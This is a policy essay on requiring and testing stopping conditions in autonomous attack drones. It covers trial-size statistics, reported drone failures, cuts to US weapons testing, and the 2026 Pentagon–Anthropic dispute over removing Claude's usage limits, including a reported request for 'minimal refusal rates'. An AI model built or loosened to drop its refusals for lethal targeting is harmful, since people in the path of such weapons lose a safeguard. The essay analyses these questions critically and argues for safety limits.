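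National needs also differ for good reasons. An interceptor defending a ship against missiles has to continue in situations where a drone over a town should turn back. Countries could agree on the format of the list, the test methods and a few minimum rules, such as a lock that blocks unapproved software, while each sets its own thresholds. This would be less ambitious than one worldwide product, but much easier to negotiate.

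A buyer's influence also depends on how much it orders. Germany's initial contracts are for 4,300 HX-2s and 2,200 Virtus drones, according to Großwald. Together, that is fewer than the number of Hornets Ukraine reportedly fired in about three months of 2026. A country at war can order more than several cautious buyers combined, so a manufacturer will listen closely to what that country wants.

Export licences could support the common criteria. JSP 936 already asks the responsible senior officers to satisfy themselves, as far as possible, that foreign partners will use British-developed AI in line with British policy. The German government considers the intended use when it decides on each sensitive export. Either country could make a licence conditional on keeping certain stops active, but it would struggle to check this after delivery and would lose some sales to countries with looser rules.

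### The case for a treaty

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants states to adopt binding international rules instead of relying on their own purchasing and legal reviews. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first issued in October 2025, calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly and on those whose functioning and effects a user cannot "understand, predict and explain".

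Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as enemy missiles, radars or warships, and only where there are no civilians. A treaty would limit how long they could operate, over what area, and how many times they could attack. People would have to be able to supervise and deactivate them as far as feasible. Where that was not feasible, the weapons would need an effective way to destroy or neutralise themselves.

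A ministry could write most of these restrictions into a specification, so the two approaches overlap. They differ most over how much must be known about a weapon. JSP 936 accepts that "we may be unable to explain any individual operation" of an AI system and relies on tests to establish the overall risk. The ICRC cites weapons that use machine learning as an example of those likely to be too unpredictable. A drone that chooses its own targets and stops 95 of 100 invalid attacks might satisfy a British buyer, but the ICRC's rules could prohibit it whatever its score.

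A stopping condition can tell a drone to turn away if its camera detects civilians, but this relies on the camera to recognise them. The ICRC would instead keep autonomous weapons out of places where civilians are present. That protects civilians better from recognition errors, but it would rule out many of the uses for which armies now want such drones, including attacks in and around towns.

The ICRC argues that legal reviews cannot settle these matters because states disagree about what existing law requires. It adds that bans have worked best when states adopted them before a weapon reached the battlefield, as they did with blinding lasers. Attack drones with autonomous functions are already in use, so states have reason to act quickly. The president of the ICRC and the UN secretary-general called on states to finish negotiating a treaty by 2026, but none appears to exist as of early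 December.

A ministry can act sooner through procurement because it does not need other governments' consent. It could require a time limit, an area limit and a self-neutralising warhead in its next tender, and under Britain's fast lane a contract might follow within three months. It could also set requirements for products that the ICRC's proposal excludes, such as decision-support software and drones whose only relevant autonomy is locking on to a target that someone has already chosen.

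A procurement specification does not restrict the weapons that other countries buy, and Russia has no reason to copy a German tender. A treaty would not bind Russia either unless Russia joined, but the treaty could create pressure on states that stayed out and give members a common rule to enforce. A ministry could also drop a limit from its next tender without telling anyone, whereas a state normally has to give formal notice before it leaves a treaty.

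## How a buyer can test whether a system stops

A ministry that requires an attack drone to stop needs evidence that it will, and no single kind of test can provide all of that evidence. Engineers run developmental tests while they can still change the design. Operational tests come later, and the U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* defines them as field tests "under realistic combat conditions". Simulations replace some or all of the drone, its surroundings and the enemy with software.

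Developmental tests can isolate one part of how a system stops. Engineers might cut a drone's radio link 500 times on a workbench and measure how long the drone takes to react. They can also read ordinary code to see which inputs matter. But recognition software learned its rules from images, so nobody can list everything that will fool it. It might detect a swapped lorry in 500 pictures and miss it in the next because of a shadow. The software also keeps changing during development, so early results may not apply to later versions.

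In an operational test, soldiers fly the finished drone against people playing the enemy, with tired operators, dirty lenses and real jamming. These flights are expensive, so there are few of them, and a two-week exercise in May doesn't test how the drone performs in snow.

A simulator can run thousands of attacks overnight, including ones too dangerous to stage, such as one in which a child runs towards the target. However, its designers have to know in advance which details matter. If simulated fog looks different to the camera from real fog, the drone may stop in one but not the other. An assessment based only on modelling or simulation does not count as operational testing under the U.S. Code. Replaying recorded video avoids artificial images, but the recording can't show what the camera would have seen if the drone had turned.

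### How many trials are enough

Suppose a drone has a probability *p* of missing a stop each time it should make one. It makes a single stop correctly with probability 1 − *p*. If the trials are independent, it makes *n* stops in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The buyer wants *n* to be so large that a drone with a miss rate of *p* would rarely get through without a miss. At a confidence level *C*, "rarely" means with a probability of at most 1 − *C*:

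(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≤ ln(1 − *C*). Because ln(1 − *p*) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

For a miss rate of 1 in 100 and 95 per cent confidence, the result is 298.1, which means 299 trials.

| Miss rate to rule out | Trials at 90% confidence | At 95% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 45 | 59 | 90 |
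| 1 in 100 | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

At 95 per cent confidence, the number of trials needed is close to three divided by the miss rate. The confidence level describes the test and is not the probability that the drone is safe. A drone that misses exactly 1 stop in 100 would still pass the 299-trial test about one time in twenty.

Good drones will also often fail this test. One that misses only 1 stop in 200, half the permitted rate, would get through 299 trials without a miss only 22 per cent of the time. One that misses 1 in 1,000 would still fail about a quarter of the time. The buyer can reduce this problem by allowing one miss, but then needs 473 trials for the same confidence. It has to choose the rule before the first flight, because a supplier that could add trials after each miss would eventually pass.

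These totals count only trials in which the drone should stop, so the buyer needs a separate set of valid attacks to measure false stops.

Courtney found that each US armed service sets its own requirements for sample sizes, statistical methods and adversarial tests, so one service might not accept another's results.

### When the numbers mislead

Ten drones that fly at the same truck on the same afternoon share the light, the weather and the software. If the first one detects that the truck is the wrong target, the others probably will too, so the buyer may learn little more from ten flights than from one.

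The trials also have to resemble the missions. Suppose a drone always stops correctly in clear air but misses one stop in five in fog, and a tenth of its missions take place in fog. Its overall miss rate is 2 per cent. It would pass 299 trials in clear air, and the buyer would wrongly conclude that the rate was below 1 per cent. Testing ten different conditions to that standard would take 2,990 trials.

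An opponent can choose the conditions after the tests are over. A certain tarpaulin, for example, might make a bus look like the approved missile launcher and cause three missed stops in ten. If the tarpaulin appears in one trial out of 100, it adds only 0.3 percentage points to the measured miss rate. An enemy who wanted the drone to kill civilians, as Senator Gallego feared, could use the tarpaulin every time and raise the rate to 30 per cent. More of the same trials would not help. The buyer needs a team that tries to fool the drone, although the team can find only the tricks it thinks of. The buyer should look at the worst result for each trick instead of the average.

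Test flights made before a software update don't show how the updated drone performs. If the recognition software changed every month, the buyer would need about 100 test flights a day to rule out a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 for each version.

Testing the parts separately costs less. A computer can quickly run new recognition software on 2,995 recorded approaches, and earlier flights still show that the drone can turn quickly enough if its flight controls have not changed. But the smaller number of flights limits what the buyer can claim about the whole system. With no misses in 2,995 recordings or in 299 flights, the buyer could be at least 90 per cent confident that the total miss rate is below about 1.1 per cent. The confidence is 90 per cent instead of 95 because either result could be due to luck.

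### The Army's network and the drone boats

In September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the US Army official responsible for authorising a new command network called NGC2, rated the prototype a "very high risk" in an internal memo. Anduril was building the network with Palantir, Microsoft and others under a $100 million contract. The memo came from a security assessment rather than a field trial. Reuters' *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025) reports that any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, and that the system did not log what users did. One outside firm's application had 25 serious code vulnerabilities, and three others each had more than 200 that still needed assessment.

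Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot and said it had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir replied that the Army had found no vulnerabilities in Palantir's platform. Chiulli's supervisor, Leonel Garciga, described the assessment as part of a process that helped the Army find and reduce such risks. None of the reported faults concerned stopping, but if a strike went wrong on a network without logs, investigators could not check whether somebody had overridden a stop.

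During an exercise in May 2025, the US Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats that used Anduril's Lattice software when boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled. They became a hazard to other vessels, and crews worked until nine the next morning to tow them ashore, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown*. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* puts the number that idled at more than a dozen. In a follow-up report, four sailors warned of an extreme risk to the force unless someone corrected and checked the software configuration immediately. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

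Idling is often a sensible response to a fault at sea, but these boats stopped in the way of others. Under the earlier definitions, this was a false stop if the inputs were sound. If they were not, the boats were right to stop but did so dangerously. A test therefore has to check both whether the system stops and what happens afterwards. In a reply quoted in Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, Anduril attributes the towing to a software fault that the company fixed before testing resumed.

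The clearest failure to stop came a month later, with another company's software. A support vessel was towing a drone boat out to sea when an operator on the dock accidentally unlocked its autonomous mode. The software was set to keep the boat 80 metres from every other object, which was impossible under tow. The boat sped off, swerved from side to side and capsized the towboat. The towboat's captain, who had no way to take control, went into the water but escaped serious injury. The journalist Katrina Manson recounts the accident in an extract from her book *Project Maven* in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026).

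L3Harris, which made the software, said the operator did not work for the company. The boats later got a physical button to block accidental commands and a clearer display of their mode. An engineer could have tested the 80-metre rule in open water hundreds of times without finding this fault, because none of those trials would have included a tow rope.

In another test that summer, one drone boat stalled, and a second hit its side and jumped over the deck. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that software failures and human error caused both accidents. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit then paused a contract with L3Harris worth close to $20 million.

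### Anduril's and Helsing's aircraft

Two of Anduril's Altius drones crashed during US Air Force tests in November 2025, one after falling 8,000 feet, according to OODA Loop's *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*. The published accounts do not connect the crashes with a stop function. A company spokesperson told Reuters, in a report carried by LexisNexis, that the crashes were isolated examples among hundreds of tests and that the Altius had flown for more than 2,000 hours. Neither account gives the total numbers of comparable flights and failures, so an outsider can't calculate a failure rate.

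Anduril also defends early fielding by arguing that an 85 per cent solution today is better than a perfect one that arrives too late. This can be true of reaching a target, because a miss may lose the buyer only a drone. But a drone that stops in only 85 per cent of the cases where it should will carry out 15 of every 100 attacks that it should have abandoned.

Helsing's HX-2 hit its target in all 17 launches in a German army trial in October 2025, while Stark's Virtus missed twice, according to United24 Media. Militarnyi, citing *WELT*, reports that the HX-2 hit its target in only five of 14 cases in Ukraine, according to a Ukrainian document sent to the German defence ministry. The document attributed most of the failures to problems with the system, including unstable video, rather than to Russian air defences.

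Seventeen hits out of 17 show, at 95 per cent confidence, only that the failure rate in those conditions was below about 16 per cent. But luck can't explain the gap. A drone that failed 16 per cent of the time would score five or fewer hits in fewer than one in 10,000 sets of 14 attempts. The Ukrainian missions must have differed from the German trial in the conditions, the version of the drone or how people counted failures.

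One report covers a case close to a stopping condition, in which the operator temporarily loses the connection. According to Zona Militar, Ukraine's 14th Regiment found that the HX-2 drone seemed to lack the AI that was supposed to pilot it in that case. A German military presentation repeated the finding. It is unclear from these accounts whether the drones then flew home, crashed or carried on, which is what a buyer would most need to know.

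Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (2026) reports that Helsing said it was unaware of the presentation and rejected several of Bloomberg's conclusions from it, including a high failure rate at take-off. The company cites hit rates close to 100 per cent in military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya, and approval for frontline use in Ukraine (Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing challenges Bloomberg claims, says Ukraine expanding HX-2 orders*). Those results support its claims about accuracy, but they include no count of attacks that the drone should have broken off.

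### Who can run the tests

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the armed services' weapons testing. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over weapons such as the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. He said a review had found redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons (*Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*, Military Times, 2025).

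An August letter to Hegseth from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) says the testing office's budget was cut by almost 80 per cent and its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. The posts listed by area in the Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) total 89 before the cut, 30 just after it and 45 by January 2026. It is unclear why the starting figures differ, but the testing office has regained some of its posts. Land warfare has recovered least, with five posts, down from 19 before the cut.

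The office's oversight list shrank from 265 weapons in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Staff told the auditors that they now had more programmes each, programmes outside their expertise, or both. GAO also found that the changes streamlined some processes.

The largest gap in oversight is in fast purchases. In February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 programmes on the Pentagon's "middle tier" route, which skips some of the usual steps. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) notes that the office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its oversight of these programmes. The office's staff worry that the services could use the route to avoid some tests. The public can also see less of the office's work. Warren and her colleagues wrote that all the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the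 end of July.

Other governments have their own testers. Germany's state technical centre WTD 51 was testing the HX-2 at an undisclosed site after the armed forces signed their first contracts for attack drones (Fiorenza, in *Bundeswehr is procuring HX-2 loitering munition, Helsing confirms*). Britain's defence ministry has the AI Model Arena, a platform for comparing models from different suppliers. Such a comparison could show early on which recognition software best distinguishes a launcher from a bus, but not whether a drone carrying that software turns away in time. It is unclear whether any weapon supplier has had to submit its stop function.

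Independent laboratories could do more of the routine testing. According to the House Armed Services Committee, a House proposal for fiscal 2027 would create a central list of university, non-profit and commercial test sites that the American military could use. A laboratory can bench-test a timer or replay a set of recordings without knowing military secrets. Laboratories are less likely to have realistic jammers, and one that depends on the supplier's fees has a reason to be lenient.

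The supplier usually has the most data. Anduril says that more than 200 of its engineers run thousands of tests a year at six sites. A small ministry could not run that many tests, but it could ask for the results.

### What Congress changed

In *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* (October 2025), Toh and Gledhill criticised a Senate draft of the fiscal 2026 defence act. Section 805 of the draft would have created an alternative test route that had fewer fixed requirements and relied substantially on suppliers to test their own products. Toh and Gledhill feared that mixing developmental and operational tests would make it harder to tell a fixable fault from an idea that doesn't work.

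The law that President Trump signed that December kept the alternative route. War on the Rocks identifies it as Section 218 and explains that certain software programmes and fast-moving products may get to use it, but access is not guaranteed. The House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* also lists a new test pathway among the act's achievements. It is unclear how much the final version relies on suppliers' own tests, so the warning about the draft may not apply in full.

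Congress kept important protections for major weapons. Under the U.S. Code, these weapons generally cannot go beyond low-rate production until initial operational testing is complete. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, contractor employees who worked on a system may not run its operational tests. However, a cheap drone may fall below the threshold for a major programme, in which case the production rule would not apply.

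Section 904 of the 2026 act also requires the defence secretary to request enough money for the testing office to do its job, but the Pentagon's next budget request cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. In the same draft bill that contained its AI rules, the Senate committee proposed that the office also check that autonomous weapons work against adversaries who adapt. Section 1533 of the 2026 act calls for a team to be set up by June 2026 to write standards and test procedures for AI models. That team could write the missing common rule on sample sizes.

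### What a buyer with few testers should demand

A small ministry can't fly 2,995 test attacks and doesn't need to. It should first require some stops that don't depend on recognition software, such as an independent timer that disarms the warhead. At one trial a minute, the timer can be tested 2,995 times on a bench in about 50 hours. An enemy could not fool it by covering objects with a tarpaulin, though engineers would still have to test it in heat, cold and vibration.

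For stops that depend on recognition, the ministry should get the raw log and video of every test flight rather than the supplier's summary. It can pick 30 flights at random, including some that the supplier counted as successes, and ask an engineer to check them. It should also keep its own copy of the data. When the Pentagon interrupted a support contract in 2025, its testing office lost access to test data for about two months because a contractor managed the collection.

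The ministry should then witness a smaller number of trials. The supplier's crew could fly the drones while the buyer's officers chose the vehicles, the decoys and when to cut the link. The officers should not tell the crew in advance which attacks the drone ought to abandon. Fifty-nine such trials without a failure to stop would rule out a failure rate of 1 in 20 in the conditions the officers chose.

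That result can be enough if the ministry limits where the drone may fly. The table uses the earlier shares of invalid attacks and a limit of one missed stop in 2,000 attempts.

| Where the drone flies | Invalid attacks per 1,000 attempts | Highest acceptable miss rate | Trials needed without a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty desert | 10 | 1 in 20 | 59 |
| Mixed country | 100 | 1 in 200 | 598 |
| Town | 500 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |

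With 59 clean trials, the ministry could approve attacks in the desert and lock the drone everywhere else. It could approve attacks in mixed terrain after more trials, perhaps including results from an ally that uses the same version. Some commanders would object that towns are where they need the drone. They could still use it there if an operator watched live video and the drone broke off its attack whenever the link failed, although jamming would then stop many of the attacks.

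The limits have to be part of the software, because a crew under fire may ignore limits that exist only in a manual. Each flight under the limits can add to the evidence if the drone sends its data back before impact and the ministry counts the times the drone failed to stop as carefully as the targets it hit.

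## Bargaining power, cost and the dispute over "any lawful use"

A ministry that knows how to test whether an AI system can be stopped must still want to require this and get suppliers to accept the requirement. In early 2026 the Pentagon used its power as a customer for the opposite purpose, to remove limits that Anthropic had placed on the military use of Claude.

### The January memo and Anthropic's two limits

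On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy, one of three coordinated memoranda described in Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The strategy gave officials 180 days to add "any lawful use" wording to every Pentagon contract for AI services. This wording lets the government use a product for any lawful purpose, even if the supplier's usage policy forbids it. In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), Tillipman notes that the strategy also directs the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that may limit lawful military applications. She takes this to cover refusals built into a model as well as contract terms.

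The memo treats much of the usual oversight as delay and states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth said in a speech that the department now regards barriers in testing and contracting as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The board that can waive non-statutory requirements meets monthly, according to GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

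By then the Pentagon and Anthropic had been arguing for months. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for its own staff, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions. Anthropic dropped all but two, which barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

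Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company. The formal letter followed in early March. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) describes the designation as the first of its kind for an American company.

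### How each side saw the dispute

Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons on reliability grounds. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet dependable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake, and that the company had based its proposed limits on its knowledge of how its models fail. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that existing law was not written with AI's capabilities in mind. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

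The Pentagon held that a company should not have a veto over lawful operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He also said the company had suggested that officials call it in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. He said, too, that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. According to court papers described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), that operation was the January one to capture Venezuela's president, and Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

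In May the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, put more weight on trust and the "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Supporters of the designation make a similar argument. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, that a company may criticise the government or turn down its business, but that an essential supplier creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

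The fear that Anthropic could shut down a model remotely seems poorly founded. The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot see, alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that the two limits existed only as written terms. The Pentagon's worry about future versions is more serious, because each new model comes with behaviour that Anthropic trained into it. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version before approving it, which gives them a chance to find new refusals.

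### What OpenAI agreed to

Hours after Hegseth announced the designation, OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon. The company accepted "any lawful use" and tied the disputed uses to existing rules, including surveillance law and the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. After a user boycott and an open letter from hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced amendments on 2 March. One bars anyone from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Tillipman thinks this wording could leave information collected incidentally outside the ban.

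OpenAI argues that its technical controls matter more than contract wording. The company says it provides its models only through the cloud, controls the safety software around them, and keeps cleared staff involved. Tillipman agrees that these controls may be the most meaningful protection, since software can prevent a use while a contract usually provides a remedy months later. But she asks whether the software or the contract would prevail if the software blocked a request that the "any lawful use" clause allowed. Altman told employees that they do not get to make operational decisions. He said he hoped good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them".

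OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today". If that wording holds, the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, including its rule on breaking off attacks, might still apply to OpenAI's work after the Pentagon revises the directive. Outsiders can't tell without the full agreement, and the Pentagon would be the first to interpret it.

A released contract file suggests that the Pentagon would have preferred a model with "minimal refusal rates". The phrase appears in a version labelled P00003, according to Biddle's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said that this was an early Pentagon draft, that the company rejected the phrase, and that the signed contract does not include it. However, The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and a document that both sides signed on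 6 February records OpenAI's agreement to a version with the same number. A government lawyer first confirmed that the file was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. A Pentagon spokesman, Jacob Bliss, later said that the phrase was in no current contract with OpenAI, according to 凤凰网's *美国防部被曝要求OpenAI提供特别版AI，对军事指令“拒绝率最低”* (2026). His statement does not rule out that an earlier contract contained the phrase, but OpenAI's own account confirms that the Pentagon asked for it.

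"Minimal refusal rates" would be a poor requirement even for a buyer that dislikes refusals. At the looser threshold in the earlier example, a drone stops 185 times in 1,000 attempts, and 95 of those stops are correct. A supplier told only to minimise stops could remove all 185. A useful requirement would limit false stops and missed stops separately.

### What the courts have decided

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and the cases went to different courts.

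| | Section 3252 of the defence code | 2018 supply-chain security act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Risk that the law covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Any person" may do so, or may "manipulate" a product |
| Ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by 2–1 |
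| Retaliation for speech | Yes, for criticising the government | No, the cause was the refusal of a contract term |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the record did not support the fear of sabotage. Under Secretary Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal determination, that "we are very close here" on contract language. The government later discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and the order that contractors end all business with the company.

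The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. It contrasted the financial harm to one company with the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September the majority held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

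Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She would have limited the law to deliberate subversion, so it would not cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions on its product. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided yet.

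The two courts disagree about much, but neither questions the Pentagon's freedom to choose another supplier. An army could use the same freedom to insist on safety, for example by refusing to buy drones from a firm that won't accept a stopping condition, without having to label the firm a security risk.

### Why a buyer's own limits are a different case

The dispute was over limits that a supplier wanted to keep, so it doesn't show that a buyer's own requirement would fail. The appeals court's majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", but the Army would expect a drone to turn back after twenty minutes if it had ordered the drone with that limit.

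The Pentagon also kept its own stopping rule for weapons in force throughout the dispute, although the White House has ordered the directive containing it revised. The dispute does show a buyer using its power to remove limits, and officials who find two restrictions intolerable may not be eager to write dozens of their own.

Part of the disagreement could have been turned into a specification. Anthropic said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and a ministry can test such a claim. The ministry could bar any language model from choosing targets until the model passed a stated test, with the same pass mark for every supplier. The limit on surveillance is harder to turn into a specification because Anthropic objected partly to what the law allows, and a better test score would not resolve that objection.

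How a supplier presents a limit may now matter as much as what the limit does. The GSA's first draft clause on AI would have prohibited AI systems from refusing work because of a supplier's "discretionary policies". Such a clause could rule out a limit that appears only in a usage policy. A supplier that wants to keep the limit should bring test results to the negotiation and ask the ministry to write the limit into the contract. Some suppliers may still prefer to say nothing after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

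### Whether contracts can replace public law

Tillipman calls the American approach "regulation by contract" and considers it inadequate for surveillance, autonomous weapons and intelligence oversight. The terms bind only the companies that signed them. The public has no part in writing them, and the two sides can amend them quickly, as OpenAI and the Pentagon did within days. The government also decides what "lawful" means when it uses the product. Under ordinary procurement rules, a supplier that disagrees normally has to keep working and seek money later.

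A supplier could instead withdraw its product, but by then the government will already have used it in the disputed way. Tillipman doubts that withdrawal is always possible, citing a Washington Post report that the administration would use government powers to keep Claude if Anthropic told the military to stop using it before a replacement was ready.

Her criticism of enforcement applies mainly to suppliers trying to restrain the government. A ministry that orders a drone that can be stopped reliably is restraining the supplier, and it can reject the drone or withhold payment. Her points about accountability still apply, because a ministry can waive its requirement as privately as it negotiated the contract. Publishing the stopping conditions would at least let legislators notice when a later contract leaves one out.

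In *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, Rozenshtein (2026) says both sides of the dispute had a point. He compares Anthropic's limits to Lockheed Martin selling the military a fighter and then deciding which missions it may fly, but he considers the government's response disproportionate. He mainly argues that a supplier's refusal can't restrain the government for long, because another firm will sell it an AI without limits, and that only legislation outlasts a change of supplier or president.

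Under Rozenshtein's approach, Congress could use procurement law to specify which AI systems the military may buy, under what conditions, and what companies must or must not build into them. On this view, a specification is one way to apply public law to a product, so Congress doesn't have to choose between public law and procurement specifications.

The case for using procurement as a stopgap is that armed forces are signing contracts now, some for ten years, while Congress is still debating its rules. A contract can also include numbers too specific for a statute, such as a 0.2-second reaction time for one model of drone. Testing under these contracts would produce results that legislators could use later. If the first hundred contracts showed that suppliers could meet a miss rate of 1 in 100 but not 1 in 1,000, Congress would have a much better idea of what to require.

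A stopgap could become permanent because it makes the problem look solved. I would leave thresholds and tests to contracts, but ask Congress to decide who may waive a stopping condition, when the public must be told about a waiver, and which targets and kinds of surveillance are acceptable. A contracting officer has neither the authority nor the time to settle those questions for the country.

### The preference for commercial products

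A buyer that wants a stopping-condition standard still faces several commercial obstacles. One is the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994, which requires American agencies to research the market before they commission something new, and to prefer commercial products that meet their needs or could be modified to do so.

Palantir showed that a supplier can enforce this preference. In 2016 it sued the Army for seeking bids to develop a new intelligence system without properly considering whether existing software would do. The Court of Federal Claims blocked the award until the Army complied with the law, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 2018. The following year, Palantir beat Raytheon to a contract for a version of the system.

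A drone maker might use the same law to challenge a stopping condition that no product on the market meets. But the courts only required the Army to look properly at what was available, not to buy Palantir's software or accept whatever commercial firms offered. The law also favours requirements that describe functions and performance, as "stop at least 95 of 100 invalid attacks" does.

Officials could protect themselves by asking firms during market research whether they can meet the stopping figure. If three firms replied that they could do so with a software change, the Army would know that modifying an existing product could be enough. If none could, it would have evidence that it needed something new. The Army should also record why it needs the stop, because bidders can challenge requirements that restrict competition more than necessary. A requirement for one manufacturer's timer would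 be much easier to challenge than one that any reliable timer could satisfy.

### Trade secrets and data rights

Suppliers will object that stopping conditions reveal how their software works. Under the Pentagon's standard terms, the government's rights in software depend largely on who paid to develop it.

| Who paid for the software | What the government normally gets |
|---|---|
| The government | The right to use and share it for any purpose |
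| Both | The right to share it for government work, usually for five years, and for any purpose after that |
| The supplier | Restricted use, with little freedom to share it |
| The supplier, for a commercial product | The supplier's usual licence, if it is lawful and meets the government's needs |

The last two rows matter most for firms that develop products with their own money. A ministry that bought such a drone might be unable to show the recognition software to an independent tester unless it had negotiated that right. It should negotiate this while several bidders are still competing, since the winner can charge far more for the same access later.

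Even extensive government rights don't make information public. American freedom-of-information law lets agencies withhold confidential commercial information, so a list that a supplier provided in confidence could stay secret. Biddle had to sue to get the AI developers' contracts, and they arrived heavily redacted. The contract should therefore require the supplier to publish the public part of its list, so outsiders don't have to request it from the Pentagon.

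The trade-secret objection is strongest for source code, model weights and exact thresholds, which a published list can leave out. It is much weaker for visible behavior, such as a drone landing when its time runs out. A competitor that reads about this behavior still has to work out how to make its own drone land reliably, and anyone who buys the drone can watch it land.

### Products that exist before the specification

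Many firms pay for development themselves and look for buyers afterwards, so an army may set a new requirement after production has begun. Suppose an independent timer costs €500 to include in a new drone but €1,500 to fit to a finished one. Refitting a stock of 2,000 drones would cost €3 million, and the firm will either ask the army to pay or look for a less demanding customer.

The army could apply the timer rule only to drones made after a certain date and restrict where older ones fly. It could also announce the rule two years before the first tender, so that firms could include the timer while the change was cheap. Software stops are easier to add, although the supplier has to repeat the tests.

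Anthropic has adapted Claude, a privately developed product, for government customers. In 2025 a commercial version refused some prompts from the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission. National security agencies had a separate version, Claude Gov, with fewer restrictions. A supplier that can loosen a finished product's limits for one customer can presumably tighten them for another, though tighter limits may be harder to test.

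### Dependence on one supplier

The Pentagon gave itself about six months to remove Claude, which shows how widely it used the model. American forces reportedly continued to use Claude in the war in Iran after the announcement. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the Pentagon had wanted a clean break to avoid the delay and expense of examining every possible use of Claude by each main contractor. The deadline was in early September, but it is unclear whether the removal is complete.

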